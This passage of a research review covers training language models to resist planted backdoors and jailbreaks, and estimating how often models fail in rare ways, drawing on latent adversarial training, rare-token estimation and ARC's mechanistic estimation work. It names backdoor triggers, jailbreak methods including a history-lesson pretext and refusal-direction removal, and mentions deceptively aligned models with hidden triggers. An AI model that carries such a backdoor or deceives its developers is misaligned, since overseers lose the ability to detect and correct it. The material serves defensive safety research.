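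Another experiment reused Redwood's injury task, type of classifier and original training data. The researchers planted eight trojans by mislabelling eight examples and repeating each one 250 times. Latent training improved slightly on adversarial training, by 1.1% against the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written and by 1.0% on the trojans. The adversarial training here changed the numbers that represent words, so the experiment didn't compare latent training with Redwood's method of training on written attacks.

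Casper and colleagues also found that in some settings, either kind of training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan, much as adversarial training could in *Sleeper Agents*. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice the change.

### Aiming at a particular kind of harm

In those experiments, any wrong output counted as success for the adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a specific target by pairing each prompt with a harmless answer and a harmful one. The adversary changed the model's activations to make the harmful answer more likely, and the model learned to prefer the harmless answer despite the change. Developers using this version need to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it.

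The researchers tested it on five language models in which an earlier team had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. As a comparison, they used DPO, the method of learning from pairs of answers that Cundy and Gleave also tried. They trained with and without the latent adversary, and never used the real keywords. A separate model then scored the answers to prompts that contained the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. The results for four of the backdoors were:

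| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent adversary | DPO with latent adversary and approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger. The last column uses a red team's earlier guesses at the triggers. They did little for DPO alone in most cases, but improved the results slightly further when combined with the latent adversary. The extra training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

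Sheshadri and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that the method solves the "Sleeper Agent" problem. They tested different backdoors from those in *Sleeper Agents*, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The scores are also averages, which can rise from −10 to 2.5 while an occasional prompt still gets a harmful answer. A developer with a catastrophe specification would need to know how often that happens. Still, the change is large and appears in every model, whereas DPO alone left most of the backdoors largely in place.

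The method also made models harder to jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that writes the start of the model's answer for it succeeded 49% of the time before this training. Training the model to refuse harmful requests reduced this to 14%, and adding the latent adversary reduced it to 7%. The success rate of an attack that automatically searches for text to append to a request fell from 20% to 4% with refusal training and to 1% with the latent adversary added. The version with the latent adversary also attacked the numerical representation of the prompt's words during training, so the latent adversary may not account for all of the further drop.

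On Llama 2 7B, the researchers also compared the latent method with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that searches for attacks in the text itself. The latent method did as well or better on all but one measure and used about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Searching through text is slow, so this difference matters to a developer who wants to repeat the loop many times. The researchers could still get the trained Llama 3 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail by claiming the subject had come up in a history lesson.

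### Removed or only suppressed

A model can stop showing a behaviour but keep the underlying ability, so the behaviour may return. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for this after training models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. They retrained each model on the same two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. Models trained without the latent adversary regained on average about 75% of their lost performance, compared with about 60% for models trained with it. Both figures are high for so little retraining. The researchers say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that latent training removes the mechanisms behind a behaviour.

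In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how this training changes a model internally. Earlier research found that whether a chat model refuses harmful requests depends mostly on a single direction in its activations. Someone with access to the model can calculate that direction by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then remove it, which makes the model refuse far less often.

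Abbas and colleagues tried this attack on three versions of Llama 2 7B. Of 520 harmful requests, the original chat model still refused 20%, the version with latent adversarial training refused 17%, and a version trained against changes to its word representations refused 38%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but latent training clearly did worse than the third method.

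Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal across many. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between the latent-trained model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model. A direction calculated from the latent-trained model was also the most effective for attacking the other two versions. The latent-trained model resisted directions calculated from the others somewhat better, but the researchers do not consider that improvement definitive.

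The result from Abbas and colleagues counts against the hope that training a model under attacks on its activations makes its good behaviour harder to undo with such attacks. It doesn't contradict the result from Casper and colleagues, who did not design the method to stop attackers who can alter activations. Abbas and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of activation attack, and did not test whether a planted trigger still worked.

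## Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs in small language models

Average safety scores, like those in Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiments, don't show how often a model still fails. Low-probability estimation is the attempt to measure a violation rate too small to detect with a random sample of any practical size.

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an ARC study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In place of a catastrophe, they used the event that the model produces one particular word next, which a computer can check instantly. They could therefore run the models billions of times, count how often the event happened, and compare each method's estimate with the count.

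### A test with known answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest score, so the same input led to the same output. They chose a target token t and let the specification C return 1 if the model's output was t, and 0 otherwise. Hilton gives the token "tree" as an example in his October 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*.

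The three models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They had one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu (2025) notes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that modern transformers can have over a hundred layers.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. In each one, every token is independent of the others, so the text is mostly nonsense. One distribution starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random fragments in capital letters. Another fills the gaps in "A for … R for … C for …" with random words that start with the right letter. The rest consist of English words, Spanish tokens, hexadecimal digits and three kinds of Python code.

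For each combination of model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came out. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a true rate between one in a billion and one in 100,000. (Two of the hexadecimal combinations had fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used them all.)

The estimation methods could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. If a token's true rate is one in ten million, that many random inputs have less than a 1% chance of producing it even once. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only when the methods were final, to avoid tuning them to the test. The results were similar on both sets of four.

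### Importance sampling

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for having done so. Write p(x) for the probability of input x under the original distribution, D, and let 1[M(x) = t] equal 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. The rate to estimate is

P = Σ p(x) × 1[M(x) = t], summed over all inputs x.

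Now let q(x) be the probability of x under some other distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × (p(x) / q(x)) × 1[M(x) = t].

This second sum is an average over inputs drawn from q. A developer can therefore sample inputs from q and count each one that produces t as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every input that produces t.

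Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when three particular tokens fill the first three positions, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing there. The true rate is then one in a billion. Let q raise each of the three chances to one half and leave the other positions alone. The model now outputs "tree" on about one input in eight, and each of those inputs has a weight of

(0.001 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹.

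An eighth of 8 × 10⁻⁹ is 10⁻⁹, the correct rate. A thousand samples from q would contain about 125 examples of "tree", enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly 10%. Random sampling would need about 125 billion inputs to find as many.

The correction works less well if q misses some of the failures. Suppose that a second set of three tokens, just as rare, also makes the model output "tree", so the true rate is two in a billion. If q favours only the first set, the second appears in about one sample in eight billion. A developer who draws a thousand samples will almost always miss it and estimate half the true rate. In about one run in eight million, the second set will appear with a weight of about 8, and the estimate will be roughly four million times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible runs, but a developer who does only one run can't rely on that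 average.

Hilton describes a trade-off in choosing the new distribution. It has to concentrate on inputs that produce the event, but if it concentrates on a tiny subset of them, the weights of the others become enormous. Estimating a rate therefore requires covering the failures broadly, whereas an attacker may need to find only one.

### Two ways to find the inputs

The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's score in that position, then makes tokens with higher estimates more likely. It starts from the original distribution. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 inputs and updates its estimates.

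This method treats the positions as independent, so it can miss combinations. If the model outputs "tree" only when the last two tokens match, no single token makes "tree" more likely by itself, so the method has no token to favour.

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, can find such combinations because it considers the whole input. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement, and accepts or rejects the change according to a fixed rule. The rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs in proportion to

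p(x) × exp(score of t on x / T),

so it favours inputs that are likely under D and also give the target a high score. The number T, called the temperature, controls the balance between the two. The method throws away the first third of the walk, which still depends on where it started.

Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automatic method for finding text that jailbreaks a model. They point out that the same approach could turn any red-teaming method into an estimator, provided someone can calculate the weights p(x)/q(x).

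### Recombining what the model computes

The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to what it computes internally, and use that distribution to estimate how often the model would output t. They can give an estimate even if none of those inputs produces t.

The simpler method records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the target would have the highest score. Hilton says ARC's first attempts to model the scores with bell curves worked poorly because the curve that fitted most of the data did not fit the extremes, which matter most for rare events.

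Quadratic Logit Decomposition makes a different assumption. Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it has condensed the input into a list of numbers, 512 of them in these models. This list, the final activation, completely determines the scores. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount.
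3. Find the direction from the average activation to the nearest point at which the model would output t.
4. Split each activation into a part a that lies along this direction and a part b that contains everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and work out what fraction of the combinations would make the model output t.

This produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones. For any given b, the values of a that lead to t form a single unbroken range, so the method can sort the a values once and count how many fall in each range. This is faster than checking every artificial activation individually.

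To see why this helps, suppose that t comes out only when both a and b are unusually large, that each is large on one input in 10,000, and that the two are independent. The true rate is one in 100 million, so 65,536 random inputs will almost certainly not produce t. But on average, about 6.5 of the a values and 6.5 of the b values will be large. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 produce t, so the estimated rate is also one in 100 million.

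The method has no advantage if only one part matters. If t depended on a alone, all the recorded a values would probably be too small, and pairing them with other b values would not change that. The estimate is also wrong if a and b are not independent, and Step 2 only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If a were never large on the same input as b, the true rate in the example would be zero, but the method would still give an estimate of one in 100 million.

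The independence assumption seems to be the method's main weakness in practice. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples than its budget allowed, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. More samples would have fixed errors from an uneven split between a and b.

### Scoring estimates by their ratio to the truth

Squared error, the usual way to score an estimate, doesn't work for probabilities this small. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a million is too high by a factor of a thousand, and its squared error is about 10⁻¹². An estimate of 9 in a million when the true rate is 10 in a million has about the same squared error, but it is only 10% too low.

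Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on r, the true rate divided by the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and grows much faster for underestimates than for overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For an estimate a thousand times too low, the loss is about 992, compared with 5.9 for one a thousand times too high.

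Several of the methods often returned an estimate of zero, which would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to give the lowest loss for that method and input distribution. They chose the adjustment for each token using only the other tokens, to avoid rewarding a method for fitting one particular token.

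The baseline was the best constant guess, which gives every token the same estimate. It stands in for random sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token and so could not tell them apart.

### Importance sampling did best

The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
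| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of activation extrapolation, and all four methods beat random sampling, though the bell curve method did so only narrowly. Even the best results were rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 4 times too low or about 11 times too high.

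The averages hide large differences between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of only 0.55 for the "A for …" prompts, where the independent-token method did little better than a constant guess. On Spanish text, recombining activations beat the random walk on all three models.

The recombination and independent-token methods both became less accurate as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which would explain why the independent-token method fell behind the random walk. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but the drop in accuracy is a discouraging sign for using either method on a model with a hundred layers.

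Importance sampling might have won by more if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had used more advanced sampling methods, as its summary of the study, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, acknowledges. ARC did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Lowering the estimate

ARC is interested in these estimates because a developer could use them in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it, and the model should then fail less often.

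Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate of its failure probability is essentially adversarial training. The estimate is a weighted count of the failing inputs that the search has found, so lowering it means training the model on those inputs. If the search finds none, the estimate is already zero and can't be lowered. So if a model fails only on inputs that contain the prime factors of RSA-2048, and the developer's red team can't produce them, this method would help no more than ordinary adversarial training.

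A method that doesn't need a failing input could provide a training signal even when the search for one fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but it is easy to estimate the string's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

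Hilton's talk gives a more realistic example, a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. The red team can't fake that future convincingly, but it could generate news articles with random details, such as the president's name. Suppose that three neurons in the model each check one detail, and that the model misbehaves if all three are active at once. An estimator that analysed the network might detect this and calculate how often it would happen, even if none of the articles had activated all three. Training could then remove the behaviour.

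Recombining activations is a first version of this idea, because it also includes combinations of activations that never occurred together. It is limited because it uses only the model's last step before the output. When an audience member asked what made the method "white-box", meaning that it uses the model's internals, Hilton agreed that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

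In these experiments, the methods that could offer a new kind of training were less accurate than those that amount to adversarial training. Latent adversarial training also works without a failing input, as Wu and Hilton note, but it doesn't estimate how often the model fails.

Wu and Hilton did not train a model to lower any of their estimates. In a related experiment in his thesis, Wu trained small networks on a simple algorithmic task by raising an estimate of their accuracy that he calculated from their structure. These networks often became more accurate than networks trained in the standard way. But ordinary accuracy is easy to measure by sampling, so the result doesn't show that the approach would work for failures nobody has seen.

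An inaccurate estimate could also misdirect training. If the recombination method overestimates a rate because a and b are not independent, gradient descent might lower the estimate by changing combinations that never occur, without affecting real failures.

### When a method reports zero

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu of Johns Hopkins University challenge both the scoring and the ranking. They object that Wu and Hilton's adjustment requires the true rates, which a developer would not know. If a search for lethal plans finds nothing, the developer has only an estimate of zero and no way to work out which small number should replace it.

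Their alternative loss accepts raw estimates, including zero. For a true rate P and an estimate e, it is

P^(α−2) × ∫ (s − P) / (s + ε)^α ds, with s running from P to e.

The integral adds up a penalty for every value between the truth and the estimate, and the penalty is largest near zero. The small number ε keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes errors by the same ratio count about equally for common and rare tokens.

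The number α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss matches Wu and Hilton's except for ε, so it penalizes underestimates more.

Parulekar and Liu applied this loss to the same models and distributions, and added a method of their own. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. If 40% of cases pass each step, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 steps, because 0.4²³ is a little under one in a billion. Their method does this with the model's final activations:

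1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, and measure how far the target's score falls short of the highest score in each.
2. Keep the 40% that come closest, and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy about in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the level it has passed.
4. Repeat until the activations kept are ones that produce t, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

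To keep the activations realistic, the moves in step 3 follow a distribution fitted to about 65,000 real activations. The final estimate is therefore the probability of t under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability under D. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
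|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of steps | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Recombining activations | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Importance sampling, which performed best in Wu and Hilton's study, performed worst here. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the target, so it returned an estimate of zero. With the settings used for α = 2, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 3,000 if the true rate is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000. These losses depend on ε, and those for importance sampling fell steeply when Parulekar and Liu increased ε.

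The two studies therefore measure different things. Wu and Hilton's adjusted results show how informative an estimate is to someone who knows how to correct it. The raw results are closer to what a developer would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published code for recombining activations. The correction improved that method's results, so the original study had somewhat understated its performance.

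### The cost of guessing too low

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the chain of steps did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, recombination was better on all three. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it seldom incurs the heavier penalty. The chain of steps is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low.

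An overestimate might cause a developer weeks of unnecessary work, while an underestimate might lead them to release a model that kills people. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. But if a method gave similarly high estimates for safe and dangerous models, the developer could not use it to choose between them.

The chain of steps was also sensitive to the choice of fitted distribution. In a small trial by Parulekar and Liu on hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model, fitting a bell curve made the estimate at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the 12 tokens. With their usual distribution, which makes extreme values more likely, this happened for 8%. A developer could not discover this error by comparing estimates with true rates, because the true rates would be unknown.

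The method is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombining activations and 3 to 7 times as long as importance sampling.

The true rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so chance can easily make the count wrong by half. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the lowest counts, the chain of steps no longer clearly won at α = 1.5, particularly on the two-layer model. It still did better than recombination for tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, which are rare but more reliably measured. For the most common targets, recombination was better on the two larger models.

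### From a single token to a catastrophe

A simple filter could stop a model from saying "tree", so that task doesn't need an estimator. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour developers worry about would involve long outputs or a series of actions. In the setting they study, one activation determines the output, and both recombination and the chain of steps rely on that. An engineering plan of several thousand tokens has a new final activation for each token, and whether the plan is lethal depends on all the tokens together.

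The specification is also far simpler than a catastrophe specification. Checking whether two tokens match is exact and takes almost no time. Wu and Hilton suggest that a program could check more complicated properties. For example, "M writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked to look for bugs in the code, ends its answer with "YES". The event would then have a precise definition, but the estimator would have to account for GPT-4's computations as well as M's, and for any mistakes GPT-4 made.

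Realistic inputs would be a problem for importance sampling in particular, because its weights depend on p(x), the exact probability of each input. When every token is independent, p(x) is a product of known numbers, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular project description. Wu and Hilton propose generating the inputs with a second language model, because the probability of each input can then be computed. The estimate would then apply to the second model's inputs, which may differ from those of real users.

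Parulekar and Liu mention some work on longer outputs. Angell and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when it receives the same prompt repeatedly, and needed far fewer samples than random testing. Other researchers try to forecast the rare failures of large deployed models from smaller tests. ARC turned instead to networks simpler than a one-layer transformer, where it hopes to calculate such rates from the weights. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has criticised this programme.

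## Calculating failure rates from a network's weights

In the scheme that the Alignment Research Center set out in 2025, the red team proposes a distribution of inputs, D, and doesn't have to find specific inputs that cause failures. The probability of failure on D might be one in a trillion. The developers calculate this failure rate from the structure of the model and the checker. They then adjust the model's weights to lower the rate, while the red team adjusts D to raise it.

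An estimate of this kind is "mechanistic" because it comes from working out what the network does to its inputs, not from running it many times and counting failures. Mechanistic training means training a model to lower such an estimate. For the engineering assistant, a red team worried about chemical plants could propose a program that generates random plant descriptions. The team wouldn't need to know which descriptions lead to a lethal plan, or to have seen one.

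### Three conditions, each met once in a million

ARC illustrates the possible savings with a checker that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. For the assistant, these might be that a plant stores a poisonous gas, that its vents face a town, and that its alarm doesn't work. Suppose that each condition holds for one plan in a million, and that an analysis of the model, the checker and the input distribution shows the three to be independent. The violation rate is then

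10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this rate by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the rates of the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or three million in total. These figures are rough, since a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. Measuring each rate to within about 10% would take a hundred million samples, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

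The developers can use so few samples only if they know that the conditions are independent, and the samples can't establish that. If the three conditions always occurred together, the violation rate would be one in a million, and a billion uses would produce about a thousand lethal plans instead of almost certainly none. Sampling separately for each condition would give a rate of about one in a million whether the conditions were independent or always occurred together, so the developers have to learn from the network itself how the conditions are related.

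ARC expects real networks to have much more complicated structure than this, too complicated for people to understand. It therefore wants an explanation written in a formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate. Most research on interpreting neural networks instead aims for a partial understanding that people can follow.

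### Passing a distribution through the layers

In 2024, ARC described a simple way to do such a calculation when the checker is also a neural network. The model and the checker together form one larger network, which takes an input and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The calculation goes through this network one layer at a time:

1. Start with a description of the input distribution.
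2. Work out approximately how the first layer's outputs are distributed.
3. Use that description to do the same for the next layer, and continue to the end.
4. Read off the probability that the last description gives to an output of 1.

If the description is a list of inputs, the method is ordinary testing. The calculated failure rate is exact for those inputs, but it is zero unless one of them causes a failure. A description that covers infinitely many inputs can avoid this problem. ARC's main example is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which needs only an average for each number in the layer and a measure of how each pair of numbers varies together. At each layer, the method chooses the Gaussian with the same averages and variation as that layer's outputs.

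Approximating a neuron's output with a bell curve that has the same average and standard deviation loses information. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its output has an average of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A bell curve with those values gives the output a 25% chance of being negative, though a ReLU's output is never negative. It also puts the chance of an output above 3 at roughly four in a million, when the true figure is 1.35 in a thousand, about 300 times higher.

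ARC also considered describing each layer as a sum of independent features, each active to a varying degree. The difficulty is choosing which features to keep. A feature that tracks how lethal a plan is might be very useful for estimating the violation rate but almost useless for describing ordinary plans. A method that picks features by how well they describe typical behaviour would probably drop it, and ARC hadn't found a better criterion.

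### A repeated bit

ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, even with better descriptions. ARC's example uses a pseudorandom function h, a fixed rule whose output of 0 or 1 looks random to anyone who can't work through the rule. The first layer of a small network takes an input x, calculates h(x), and passes on both x and the result. The second layer calculates h(x) again and returns 1 if the two results match.

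The stored value of h(x) always matches the second calculation, so the true probability of returning 1 is 1. But a simple description of the first layer's output can't express the connection between x and h(x). It models the stored value as a coin toss independent of x, so the second calculation looks like another independent toss. Two such tosses match half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

An error of a factor of two would hardly matter to a developer, but the error doubles with each additional bit. If the network compared 30 such bits, the method would estimate a probability of about one in a billion for an event that always happens.

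ARC hopes a better method would detect that both layers calculate the same thing, and would toss the coin only once. That requires describing all the layers together, but such a description might include combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the network includes a check on its own calculations, some of those impossible combinations would fail the check, and the estimate would include failures that can't happen.

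Excluding all impossible combinations doesn't work either, because the estimate would then be the exact violation rate on some set of real inputs, which is above zero only if that set includes a failure. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being perfectly safe and a 50% chance of failing on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its violation rate is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to possible combinations would generally have to return zero. ARC's tentative solution is to keep only summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution have all of them at once.

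### The 3-SAT barrier

There is also a general reason to doubt that any method can work. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, which means that computer scientists don't expect any fast method to manage it in every case. ARC explains this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula such as

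(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

This formula is easy to check because it has only 32 possible assignments. Of these, 20 satisfy it, so a random assignment does so with probability 0.625. Nobody knows an efficient general way to tell whether a formula with hundreds of variables has even one satisfying assignment. If a model proposed a lethal plan whenever its input satisfied a large formula of this kind, developers couldn't calculate its violation rate accurately.

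They could still make a reasonable guess by treating the groups as independent. Each group of three fails on one of its eight possible combinations, so it holds with probability 7/8. This gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 0.67, for the formula above. For a randomly generated formula, this method gives exactly the average probability over all the formulas that could have been generated.

The estimate can also improve as the estimator accounts for more structure. Suppose x₁ appears in 20 groups of a large formula, never with a "not". Setting x₁ to true satisfies all 20 at once, so the estimate should be about seven times higher than simple multiplication gives.

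The guess would be poor if somebody had deliberately chosen a formula with many solutions, and training likewise selects a network's weights instead of leaving them random. ARC replies that an estimate only needs to reflect information available to the model or its training process. If training selected a formula because it had many solutions, that information was available during training, and using it took only a practical amount of computing. ARC hopes to run a second process alongside training that would start by treating the network as random and update the estimate as the weights changed.

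Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would not explain them, but a record of how each piece of structure arose might.

The reply's lower standard suits deliberate failures better than accidental ones. A deceptively aligned model has some internal process for deciding when to act, which an estimator might detect, but an accidental failure on one strange input in a billion may not correspond to anything that training selected for.

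### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that gave it a way to measure progress. According to the conjecture, for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure if the explanation isn't much longer than the list of weights.

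In ARC's notation, θ is the weights, π is the explanation and G is the estimate. The network M_θ now includes the checker, and it takes both a random input x and a context c. The context might be the kind of project the assistant is working on. For any tolerance ε, the conjecture requires that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

in a running time of at most a constant times that of 1/ε² runs of the network. The left side is the estimate's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the average squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results.

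ARC added the context because, without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer and the method could copy it. Because the explanation has to work for randomly chosen contexts, it has to describe how the network works.

Matching sampling would not be enough for a developer worried about catastrophes. Suppose the violation rate is one in a million and the budget allows 10,000 runs, so ε² is 1/10,000. The right side is then about 10⁻¹⁰, which allows a typical error of 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate itself. A method that always returned zero would meet that standard. ARC acknowledges that sampling is hard to beat when a network's behaviour is effectively random, but it expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The programme's usefulness depends on this expectation.

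A version called "train and explain" also requires developers to be able to find the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If finding it took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose an analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would use those results to update its predictions only for the hundred inputs tested. Its predictions for the rest would change only if there were an explanation of why they also return 1. For the same reason, good behaviour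 in tests would not by itself lower a mechanistic estimate of a model's violation rate on unseen inputs.

The conjecture is bold because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### Wide networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which beat random sampling on untrained networks. (Gabriel Wu, who ran the token experiments with Hilton, is a different person.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The researchers set the weights at random and estimated each network's average output when its inputs followed a bell curve.

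Like ARC's 2024 sketch, their method passes a description through the layers, but it keeps more than averages and pairwise variation. It uses cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with these two. Later cumulants involve three or more neurons at a time and measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width (the number of neurons in each layer). A higher K gives a more accurate answer on a wide enough network but takes more computation.

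For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof covers networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. It also assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU, and that the required error is small enough compared with the width.

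Wu and colleagues then tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, comparing the method's estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers (those between the input and the output), the method needed about a thousandth of the computing that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With four, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth. With eight, the version that used the most computing did worse than sampling. Each layer adds some error, and the researchers conjecture that the squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of n neurons each, so deeper networks would also have to be wider.

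These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make the code fast.

The test closest to the catastrophe problem replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. At probabilities around one in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%. The relative error of 5,695 random samples would be about 1,000%, and reducing it to 30% would take more than six million samples.

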